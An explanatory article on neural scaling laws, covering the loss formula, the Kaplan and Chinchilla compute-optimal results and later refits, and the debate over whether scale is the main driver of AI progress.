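# Scaling laws across AI domains, and whether scale is the main driver of AI progress

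## What a scaling law is

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's error from the model's size, the amount of data it trains on, or the computing power used to train it. Researchers obtain one by training a series of models at different scales, measuring the error of each, and fitting a curve to the measurements. For language models, the curves are smooth enough that a developer can use small, cheap experiments to forecast how a far more expensive model will perform.

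Many developers and investors let scaling laws guide major investment decisions, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the field by an international group of experts. Many researchers also consider scale the main reason AI has improved so fast. Their critics argue that better methods account for much of the progress, that low error is a poor measure of ability, or that the pattern holds for text and images but may not hold for other domains, such as robotics. Much of this disagreement depends on which quantities the curves relate.

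### Size, data, compute and loss

A neural network contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changes them in small steps to improve the network's predictions. The number of parameters, usually written N, is the model's size. A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the study that made scaling laws prominent, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) counted about 1.4 tokens per word in their collection of web pages.

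Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). When a transformer, the network design behind most current language models, processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter. The total is about six operations per parameter per token, or C ≈ 6ND. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, applies this rule to several openly available models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. That model has 8 billion parameters and trained on 36 trillion tokens, so its training took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2025, about sixty times as much.

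Loss is the error that training is meant to reduce. A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half, 4.6 if it was one in a hundred, and zero if the model was certain of the right token. The model's cross-entropy loss is the average of these losses over text it did not train on. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of about 10.8.

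Log-perplexity is another name for the same average. OpenAI's November 2026 essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for the company's recent models. These figures cannot be compared with losses from other studies, because OpenAI measured them on its internal code, and code is easier to predict than prose. The way a developer splits text into tokens also changes the figure.

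The classic scaling laws describe pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large and varied body of data. Later stages refine the model. The most important of these is now reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces outputs and training rewards the good ones, such as correct solutions to mathematics problems. Developers have used RL to teach models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI acknowledges that such reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a scaling law for pretraining loss does not capture this source of improvement.

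### The general formula

Most scaling laws are versions of one equation:

L(x) = E + A·x^(−α)

Here x is whatever the researcher scales up (parameters, tokens or compute) and L(x) is the resulting loss. E is the irreducible loss, the part that no model could remove. The constant A sets the height of the curve, but it depends on the units and on how the text is split into tokens, so its value has little meaning on its own. The exponent α sets how fast the loss falls. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) fitted this form to models of images, video and mathematics problems, and called the second term the reducible loss.

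Part of the loss is irreducible because data are partly unpredictable. After the words "she opened the", the next word might be door, letter or window, and even a perfect predictor could only give each its proper probability. Henighan and colleagues propose that E estimates the entropy of the data, meaning its built-in unpredictability, and that the reducible loss measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. This interpretation assumes that an unlimited transformer with unlimited data could match the true probabilities exactly. The researchers could estimate E well for tiny images of 8 × 8 pixels, where the loss of models with a billion parameters had nearly reached it. For language, they could not get a meaningful estimate even from the largest models of 2020. Six years later, OpenAI still does not know the value of E for its own test data.

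A power law is a relation in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. The reducible loss behaves this way, and taking logarithms makes it visible. Subtract E from both sides, take the logarithm, and the equation becomes

log(L − E) = log A − α·log x

which is a straight line in log x with slope −α. On a chart where each step along either axis stands for a multiplication by ten, the points fall on a line, and a steeper line means faster returns. The subtraction matters. If one plots the whole loss, the line bends and flattens as it nears E. It also fails at the other end, where models are too small to have learned anything. Epoch AI's *scaling laws literature review* describes the typical course as a start at the level of random guessing, then a power-law stretch, then a plateau at the irreducible loss. The straight line is the middle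 of that course.

### How much the exponent matters

Kaplan and colleagues found that α is 0.05 for language models when x is compute. At that value, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a drop of about 11%. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.05), or 2²⁰, times as much compute, which is about a million times.

With an exponent of 0.3, ten times the compute halves the reducible loss, and the millionfold increase that halved it before would cut it to one sixty-fourth. The two middle rows of the table use exponents that Henighan and colleagues fitted for small images, 0.10 at 32 × 32 pixels and 0.19 at 8 × 8. None of their compute exponents was close to 0.3.

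| Exponent α | Fall in reducible loss from 10× compute | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11% | about 1,000,000× |
| 0.10 | 21% | about 1,000× |
| 0.19 | 35% | about 38× |
| 0.30 | 50% | about 10× |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that pace, a halving takes between eight and nine years with an exponent of 0.05, and under a year and a half with an exponent of 0.3.

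The language and image exponents can't be compared directly, because Kaplan and colleagues fitted their 0.050 to the whole loss, with no E in the formula, while the image exponents describe only the loss above an irreducible floor. If half of a language model's loss were irreducible, a slope of 0.05 in the whole loss would mean a slope of 0.10 in the reducible part at that point. Part of the gap between the language and image exponents therefore comes from this difference in fitting. How much depends on the floor for language, which nobody has measured.

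### More than one input

The one-variable formula holds only while nothing else is in short supply. A small model given ever more text eventually stops improving because it has no room to represent what the text contains; a huge model given little text ends up with parameters it cannot train properly. To handle both limits at once, researchers often use a version with two terms, which Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty (2025), in *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?*, set out in a survey of more than 50 studies:

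L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Each term shrinks only when its own input grows. If N stays fixed while D grows without limit, the loss approaches E + A/N^α, and no amount of data can lower it below that value.

Training compute is roughly 6ND, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can train either a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. The split that gives the lowest loss is called compute-optimal. Finding it is probably the most practical use of scaling laws, and two well-known studies reached different answers.

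### A fitted regularity

"Law" is too strong a word for these formulas. Physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the motion of its molecules. Kaplan and colleagues compared their scaling laws to the gas law, but acknowledged that they had no such derivation. They had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their formulas, and so no sure way to tell when to trust them. Theorists have since proposed several explanations, but the formulas people use still come from fitting curves to trained models.

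Researchers fitting a scaling law make choices such as which equation to use, how to count parameters and which training runs to include. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of how researchers make these choices, warns that changing them can lead to a completely different conclusion. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) accepts the general pattern but raises the possibility that the curve's standard functional form is an artifact of fits with too little freedom. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model because different ranges can have different slopes.

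The 2020 study illustrates the danger of extrapolating a trend too far. A power law with no floor approaches zero loss, which is impossible for natural language, so Kaplan and colleagues knew that their trend had to level off somewhere. They also noticed that two of their equations would eventually contradict each other, because the loss predicted from compute would fall below what the slowly growing data could support. They estimated that this would happen at about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, which was far beyond any model they had trained. Today's largest runs use more than a hundred times that much compute, so by the study's own estimate, its equations cannot all hold at the present scale.

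The regularity is still not a fluke. Some of the trends in that study span more than seven orders of magnitude, which is remarkable in computer science. But forecasts deserve less confidence the further they extend beyond the data.

### Three claims that people run together

"Scaling works" can mean that loss falls predictably as models grow, that ability rises as loss falls, or that this process explains AI's progress. The evidence is considerably stronger for some of these claims than for others, and accepting one does not require accepting the next.

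The best-supported claim about scaling is that loss falls predictably with scale. It is also the easiest to check, because researchers can fit a curve to the results from small models, train a larger one, and compare its loss with the prediction. They still disagree about how far the curve extends and how generally it applies.

The claim about ability also depends on a link between predicting tokens and doing things that people want done. Definitions often don't separate the two. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines scaling laws as relationships between a model's size or resources and its "performance", which can mean either loss or success at real tasks. Kaplan and colleagues were more careful, and left open for later work whether lower loss brings better results on language tasks. OpenAI now argues that it does, and that successive drops in log-perplexity brought fluent conversation,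 then useful reasoning, then major results in mathematics. But the same essay grants that perplexity "does not directly correspond to a task we care about", and that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which level. OpenAI also withdrew its GPT-4.5 model even though, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, its technical gains were in line with scaling laws. The withdrawal is evidence more about commercial value, which may be an investor's main concern, than about ability.

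The claim that scale explains AI's progress is a causal claim about history, and a scaling law alone cannot establish it. One would also have to know how much compute and data grew, and what else changed in the meantime. Better methods change the curve itself, so that the same compute yields a lower loss, and models released a few years apart lie on different curves. Using OpenAI's published figures, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the log-perplexity of the company's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This trend is measured over time, so it combines the effects of compute, data and methods and is not a scaling law. OpenAI credits the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and in compute, but does not say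 how much came from each.

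## How scaling laws were found in language and image models

### Learning curves before 2020

Long before deep learning, researchers plotted how a program's error fell as it trained on more examples. Theorists expected these learning curves to follow power laws. In the early 1990s Amari and colleagues used methods from statistical physics to derive exponents of 0.5, 1 or 2, depending on what they assumed about the problem. Measurements were rarer and usually covered a single task. For example, Banko and Brill (2001) trained programs to choose between easily confused words, and the errors seem to follow a power law in the amount of training text.

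Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu ran the first broad test of scaling in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained networks to translate German into English, predict text, classify photographs and transcribe speech. For each task they took random subsets of the training data, each about twice as large as the one before, with the largest hundreds of times the size of the smallest. They trained networks of many sizes on each subset and kept the one with the lowest error on fresh data. The project used about 50 years of processor time.

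Error followed a power law in the amount of data for every task, but the exponent was 0.07 for predicting words, 0.09 for predicting characters, 0.13 for translation, 0.30 for speech and 0.31 for photographs. Doubling the data therefore cut the error by about 4% in word prediction and by about 19% in speech. All the exponents were below those that theorists had derived, and Hestness and colleagues could not explain the gap.

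Hestness and colleagues found that changing a network's design moved the curve up or down but did not change its slope. Two quite different designs for predicting words had almost exactly the same exponent. If that were true in general, a better design would bring a one-off gain, and any further gain would have to come from more data. The evidence is limited, though, because they tried only a few designs, none of them a transformer.

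The curves also held only within a certain range of data sizes. Image classifiers trained on fewer than about 25 pictures per class did no better than guessing. Small networks stopped improving once they had more data than they had the capacity to learn from. A speech network with 1.7 million parameters levelled off at about 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at about 860 hours.

In *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019) put network size and data into one formula. They trained networks on six image datasets and three text datasets, varying size and data together, and used the two-term formula L(N, D) with an extra factor for networks too small to beat guessing. To test it, they fitted it to networks with at most one-sixteenth of the parameters and one-eighth of the data, then forecast the error of the full-size networks.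 The forecasts were typically within 5%. The networks were small even for their time, and the largest text model had 41 million parameters.

OpenAI soon tested language models at a much larger scale. Its results were very similar, as Rosenfeld later noted in *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021).

### Three power laws for language

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers on text from web pages. They measured the effect of each input while keeping the others plentiful and found three power laws.

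| Input | Range tested | Exponent | Fall in loss from doubling the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 768 to 1.5 billion | 0.076 | 5% |
| Tokens | 22 million to 23 billion | 0.095 | 6% |
| Compute | eight orders of magnitude | 0.050 | 3% |

The compute law assumes that the developer splits the compute between size and data in the best way.

The shape of the network had little effect on its performance. Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 while holding the number of parameters fixed, and the loss changed by only a few percent. A model with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48. This is a large part of why the study drew so much attention, since developers could apparently improve a model by making it bigger, without worrying much about its architecture. But the result applies only to variations on the transformer. They also trained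 LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The LSTMs matched transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones, where there is more context to use.

The study's advice on how to divide compute between model size and data became its most influential and most disputed result. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is compute, while the amount of data grows as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model more than five times larger but train it on less than twice as many tokens. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. They also advised stopping training early, when the loss is still about 10% above the level the model would eventually reach. By their estimate, a large model that stops early needs 65% less compute than a smaller model that reaches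 the same loss by training almost to its limit.

Hestness and colleagues had found something close to the opposite. In their experiments, ten times the data needed only four to eight times the parameters, so data grew faster than model size. But they were looking for the best network for a given dataset, regardless of compute, while Kaplan and colleagues were looking for the best use of a given amount of compute.

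Developers focused on making models larger. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion. All three trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

### Images, video and mathematics

In 2020, researchers did not yet know whether these regularities came from language or from neural networks in general. Henighan and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained nearly the same transformer on about 100 million web images, 100 hours of video, images paired with captions, and computer-generated mathematics problems. The general formula fitted every domain, and the compute exponents for video (0.14) and mathematics (0.17) were within the range they found for images.

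The best model size also grew with compute at a similar rate in every domain, with exponents between 0.64 and 0.75. This was weaker support for favouring larger models than it appeared, because one group had measured all the domains with similar methods, and a flaw in those methods could have affected every result.

Henighan and colleagues also retrained image-generating models to classify photographs. The classification error kept falling as the models grew, even at sizes where the loss on generating images had almost stopped improving. A flat loss curve therefore does not necessarily mean that larger models have nothing more to learn. On mathematics problems harder than those in training, however, a model's score depended on how well it did on the training problems, and extra size brought no benefit beyond that.

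Both OpenAI studies measured how well a model predicts data. In *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021), Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues at Google instead measured how often image classifiers give the wrong answer. They trained transformers with 5 million to 2 billion parameters on up to 3 billion roughly labelled images, then tested them on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

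The error rate followed a power law over about two orders of magnitude of compute and flattened at both ends. Zhai and colleagues described the whole curve with

error = a·(C + d)^(−b) + c

The constant d flattens the curve at low compute. Even a model with almost no training gets some answers right by always choosing the most common class, so the smallest models do better than a pure power law predicts. The constant c sets a minimum error at high compute. The largest model, which classified 90.45% of the photographs correctly, had begun to do worse than the straight line predicts. ImageNet itself may be part of the reason. When the team scored the model against corrected labels, it was barely better than its predecessors, which led them to think that scores on the test were close to their maximum.

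Here too, either model size or the amount of data could limit performance. One mid-sized model's error never fell below 27% with 30 million training images, but reached 19% with a larger collection. Extra images made no difference for the smallest model.

### Chinchilla

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind re-examined how to split compute between model size and training data. They trained more than 400 language models, ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split in three ways.

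In one method, the team trained models of each size for four different lengths of time, then used the training curves to find which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. The size of the model with the lowest loss grew as C^0.50, where C is compute.

Another method held compute fixed. For each of nine budgets, between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, the team trained models of many sizes and gave each one as many tokens as the budget allowed. They then fitted a parabola to each budget's losses as a function of model size to find the size with the lowest loss. That size grew as C^0.49, where C is the compute budget.

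For the last method, they fitted the two-term formula to the final losses of all the runs:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The best split follows from this formula with a little algebra. If compute is fixed at 6ND, a model that is 1% larger has to train on about 1% fewer tokens. The larger size lowers the loss by about 1% of α·A/N^α, and the lost data raise it by about 1% of β·B/D^β. At the best split these two effects cancel:

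α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

Substituting D = C/6N shows that the best size grows as C^(β/(α+β)), which with these exponents is C^0.46.

All three answers are close to C^0.5, the exponent at which model size and data grow in equal proportion. The difference from Kaplan and colleagues' earlier advice grows with compute. With a thousand times the compute, they would make the model about 155 times larger and use 6.5 times the data, while Hoffmann and colleagues would multiply each by about 32.

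The result also produced a rule of thumb, which the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts at about 20 training tokens per parameter. Gopher had used about one token per parameter.

DeepMind tested the prediction by training a model, Chinchilla, with about as much compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

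### Why the smaller model wins

The formula gives an expected loss for each model. The calculation below uses the unrounded constants (E = 1.6934, α = 0.3392, β = 0.2849). Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered these from comments in the DeepMind study's source files (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024).

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens, D | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
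| Compute, 6ND | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Irreducible loss, E | 1.693 | 1.693 |
| Loss from limited size, A/N^α | 0.053 | 0.085 |
| Loss from limited data, B/D^β | 0.221 | 0.142 |
| Predicted loss | 1.967 | 1.921 |

More data would have improved Gopher far more than more parameters would. According to the formula, cutting its parameters to a quarter adds 0.032 to the loss, but training on almost five times as many tokens removes 0.078. By the 6ND rule, Chinchilla also used about a sixth more compute, which accounts for only 0.006 of the improvement. Even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have a loss of 1.914, hardly better than Chinchilla's.

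The predicted improvement of 0.046 is about a sixth of Gopher's reducible loss, and Chinchilla also did clearly better on tests. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla was worse in only four subjects. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of language tasks, Chinchilla scored 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%.

The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because Chinchilla also had a better optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training), a slightly different mix of data, and a modified way of splitting text into tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the new optimizer lowered the loss by itself, but with only two models of this size, they could not separate the effects at that scale. A smaller experiment provides better evidence. At 10²¹ FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model size of about 4.7 billion parameters,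 and DeepMind's gives about 2.9 billion. The team trained a model of roughly each size, with similar shapes, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

### Why the two studies disagreed

The two teams had trained similar networks on similar text but reached very different exponents. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference partly to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers normally raise it during a short warm-up and then lower it gradually. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule of about 130 billion tokens for all their models and took many of their measurements long before it ended. The learning rate was still high at those points, so the losses were worse than they would have been with a schedule that ended there.

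Experiments have shown that the schedule explains little of the gap. The explanation is plausible, though, and many accounts repeat some version of it. *Agentic Large Language Models* still attributes the gap to measurements from early in training.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan's result and then corrected the choices behind it one at a time. They analyzed more than 900 training runs on two collections of web text, OpenWebText2 and RefinedWeb. Each row of the table keeps the corrections from the rows above it, except that the last row drops the gradual lowering of the learning rate.

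| Set-up | Size exponent, OpenWebText2 | Size exponent, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's choices | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the compute of the final layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Fit the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the batch size and optimizer for each model size | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The starting values are above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues first measured an exponent of 0.88, then lowered it to 0.73 by adjusting for batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates.

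When Kaplan and colleagues counted compute, they left out the language model's final layer, which turns its internal calculations into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. This omission understates the compute by about 10% for the largest models that Porian and colleagues trained and by about 90% for the smallest. The warm-up lasted for about 1.6 billion tokens, and small models had to get through it before they could train properly, so they seemed to need more data than they did. Larger models therefore seemed to need little more data than small ones. Changing the learning-rate schedule to suit each run, as Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended, moved the exponent by only 0.03.

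Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion starting from Chinchilla. They asked what exponent Kaplan's team would have found if the Chinchilla formula were exactly right. Kaplan's team had not counted embedding parameters, which convert each token into numbers the network can process. These are a negligible share of a large model's parameters, but half of the total in a model with about 10 million other parameters. Pearce and Song simulated 20 models in the same size range as Kaplan's, left out the embeddings, and got an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which version of the Chinchilla constants they used. They also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

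Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap to Kaplan and colleagues' miscounting, while Porian and colleagues also had to fix the warm-up and the tuning to explain it. Both groups agree that the miscounting distorted the results most for small models, and that Chinchilla's exponent is about right for large ones.

Kaplan and colleagues' exponent was wrong, even though it fitted the data extremely well. When Porian and colleagues reproduced the original set-up, a straight line explained at least 99.8% of the variation in the best model size. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embeddings because doing so gave cleaner curves. A line can closely fit the models already trained and still have the wrong slope for larger ones.

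The same choices, and the missing floor in Kaplan's formula, affect how fast loss appears to fall with compute. Kaplan and colleagues found a compute exponent of 0.057 before adjusting for batch size. Pearce and Song count all parameters and include a floor, and they calculate an exponent of 0.178 for the reducible loss. At that rate, ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss.

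### Refitting Chinchilla

Chinchilla's numbers also had problems. Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI noticed that the formula DeepMind had fitted disagreed with its other two methods. When extrapolated to Chinchilla's compute, the formula gives an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, but DeepMind had trained the model on 20. Besiroglu and colleagues did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the training runs from a published chart, reading each model's size and compute from the position of a dot and its loss from the dot's colour.

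Their refitted formula is

L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

The corrected fit recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other methods, and its size exponent is 0.51. Members of the DeepMind team confirmed that their fitting program had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made it stop before it reached the best fit. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 added to the discrepancy, because it inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset.

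The early stop also explains why Hoffmann and colleagues reported a strangely narrow range for the size exponent from the formula fit, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that a range this narrow would take about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) applies a more exact way of recovering data from charts to the same figure. The resulting range is about 0.045 wide, more than forty times the original width, and its central value is still about 0.50.

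The refitted formula predicts a loss of 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla's is still lower, but by 0.026 instead of 0.046. The irreducible loss has risen by 0.12 and the data term has shrunk by almost half, yet neither prediction has moved by more than about 0.05, because the errors in the individual terms largely cancel. Within the range of the data, the predicted loss is therefore much more reliable than the exponents or the irreducible loss.

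Outside that range the errors no longer cancel. For a model with 400 million parameters, DeepMind's training-curve method gives a recommended training set of 8 billion tokens, and its original formula gives 9.2 billion. For a trillion parameters, they give 21 trillion and 94 trillion. The size exponents differ by only 0.04, which was too little to matter in the experiments but leads to a fourfold difference in the recommended amount of data at this larger size.

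Better statistics alone won't produce one correct ratio of tokens to parameters, because the best ratio also depends on the data. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bi and colleagues at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which found that higher-quality data lower the best ratio. Researchers are also still questioning the methods. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), a study of the difficulties of estimating scaling laws, cites work from the same year on systematic biases in DeepMind's parabola method.

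The formula itself may also change. *Skaling* (2026) proposes one that combines Chinchilla's exponents with the way Kaplan's formula links model size and data. In one comparison, its error when extrapolating to larger models was 0.47, about a third of the Chinchilla formula's 1.48. When extrapolating far in both directions, its error was 2.32, only slightly lower than the Chinchilla formula's 2.46.

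### Forecasting large models

Scaling laws with uncertain exponents can still give developers forecasts that are accurate enough to use. In the best-known example, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of internal code. According to its 2023 technical report, the company fitted a power law with a floor to smaller models trained in the same way, none of which used more than one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run, and it was very accurate.

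OpenAI made this forecast before it knew the result, which is a harder test than fitting a curve to finished models. But the task was narrower than finding the best split between model size and data, because OpenAI only had to extend one curve for one consistent training recipe. OpenAI did not publish the model's size or training compute, so outsiders can't refit the curve as Besiroglu and colleagues refitted Chinchilla's.

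Today developers use scaling laws for many smaller decisions too. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas describe how researchers use them to choose optimizers, datasets and network designs by extrapolating from training runs that use little compute. To study how best to do this, they collected results from 485 published models and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws. Dividing compute remains a central use, and Weng's *Understanding Scaling Laws in Deep Learning* presents scaling laws as a framework for doing so. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), written from experience of training models, calls scaling the foundation of the industry but warns that it is harder in practice than people now assume.

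Many developers no longer aim for the compute-optimal split, because it ignores the cost of running the model after training, which is lower for a small model. If millions of people will use a model, it can be worth training a small one far past the compute-optimal point. Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B on about 4,500 tokens per parameter, more than 200 times Chinchilla's ratio. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues found that loss remains predictable when developers overtrain models this way, in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* (2025).

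## The case that scale is the main driver of AI progress

Some of the researchers who measured these curves came to believe that scale explains most of AI's recent progress, and that further scaling will eventually produce systems as capable as people. The general idea is older than the curves, and its best-known statement contains no formulas.

### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods able to exploit large amounts of computation are ultimately the most effective, by a wide margin.

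The argument starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Researchers usually treat the compute they have as fixed, and if it were, the main way to improve a program would be to build in what people already know about the problem. But far more compute becomes available not long after a typical project ends, and a program that can use it overtakes one that relies on built-in knowledge.

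One of Sutton's examples is chess, where a computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by searching through enormous numbers of possible moves. Most computer chess researchers had been trying to program an understanding of the game instead. Sutton finds the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In speech recognition, statistical methods that needed much more computation outperformed early programs that contained knowledge about words and the human vocal tract.

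Sutton's essay generalizes from a handful of fields and doesn't estimate the rate of progress or what a given sum of money will buy. Its argument still allows for the importance of ideas, since somebody had to invent the methods that used the extra computation. The essay also doesn't endorse language models. Sutton doubts that they learn in the right way, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a February 2026 interview with the head of the AI developer Anthropic.

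### GPT-3 and the scaling hypothesis

Kaplan and colleagues published their curves in January 2020. Four months later OpenAI presented GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters as its predecessor, GPT-2. The curves were part of the justification for this increase. Brown, Mann and colleagues noted in the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models Are Few-Shot Learners*, that loss had improved smoothly with scale, and they reasoned that in-context learning might too. In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, without further training.

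Kaplan's law for parameters predicts that a model 117 times larger will have a loss about 30% lower, provided it has enough data. The law did not predict how much more capable that reduction would make the model. OpenAI trained eight models, the largest with 175 billion parameters, and the loss stayed close to a power law. The larger models were also better at in-context learning, and the improvement was sometimes abrupt. A model with 13 billion parameters got about half of two-digit additions and subtractions right, while the largest got nearly all of them right.

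The writer Gwern Branwen became the best-known advocate of a stronger claim, the scaling hypothesis, which is that intelligence comes from simple units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience at a large enough scale. If this is right, researchers who have a network design that keeps improving as it grows don't need separate theories of reasoning, memory and planning, because a large network will develop those abilities when they are the easiest way to lower its loss.

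A model can lower its loss a long way by learning spelling, grammar and common phrases, but the remaining loss comes from harder predictions. For example, if a character in a story loses her keys on page 2 and arrives home on page 40, a model that has kept track of the keys will give a higher probability to a sentence in which she knocks. Such cases are rare and barely affect the average loss, but a model can't get close to the irreducible loss without handling them. Small models rely on memorized or superficial patterns, but large models trained on varied text eventually run out of these, so a small fall in loss late in the process may improve a model's abilities more than a large fall early on.

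The essay *larger language models may disappoint you*, written by a sceptic after GPT-3, sets out the enthusiasts' argument, starting with the claim that "loss scaling will continue". It attributes roughly the same argument to Branwen. The sceptic expected people to make wonderful things with larger models, but predicted that the models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. Language models have since produced major results in mathematics, so that prediction was wrong. But developers also changed how they train the models, most importantly by adding reinforcement learning, so the failed prediction does not prove the scaling hypothesis.

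### Amodei's "big blob of compute"

Dario Amodei co-wrote both of OpenAI's 2020 scaling studies and is now chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei told Patel about a document from 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which argued that clever techniques matter little and that only about seven things matter a lot. These are:

- the amount of raw compute
- the quantity of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
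- the length of training
- an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting text or reaching a goal
- two further conditions that keep the calculations numerically stable.

Amodei still holds this view. He sees the pretraining laws as one instance of a wider pattern, which he says Anthropic now also sees in reinforcement learning.

Much of this list is not compute. Researchers who measure algorithmic progress usually include better training data in it, while Amodei counts good data as an ingredient of scaling. Some of the disagreement about what drives progress is therefore about how to classify such improvements. Amodei's broad version of the hypothesis is more plausible than the claim that only compute matters, but it is also harder to refute.

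Amodei uses the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 to show why broad training data matters. GPT-1 trained on a narrow collection of fiction, and improvement on that kind of text did not carry over well to other tasks. GPT-2 trained on a broad selection of web pages and started to generalize. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it could continue the pattern, which amounts to a crude linear regression.

One difficulty for this view is that models train on trillions of tokens, while no person encounters that many words in a lifetime. Amodei calls this a real puzzle. The proposed answer is that human brains start with structure from evolution, whereas a network starts as random numbers, so pretraining has to supply some of what humans get from evolution as well as some of what each person learns. This is an analogy, and Amodei doesn't claim to have the full explanation, but guesses that the puzzle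 probably doesn't matter.

Amodei has grown more confident in scaling. In 2019 Amodei thought it had about an even chance of working. By February 2026 Amodei put the probability of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. Amodei also told the Financial Times, "We don't see anything slowing down", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei declares "there is no end to the rainbow"*. In June 2026 Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that scaling laws had more than a decade of evidence behind them, and that another year or two would probably be enough to reach the "country of geniuses" level. The essay describes scaling laws as predicting exponential growth in general cognitive ability, but the laws Amodei helped to measure predict loss.

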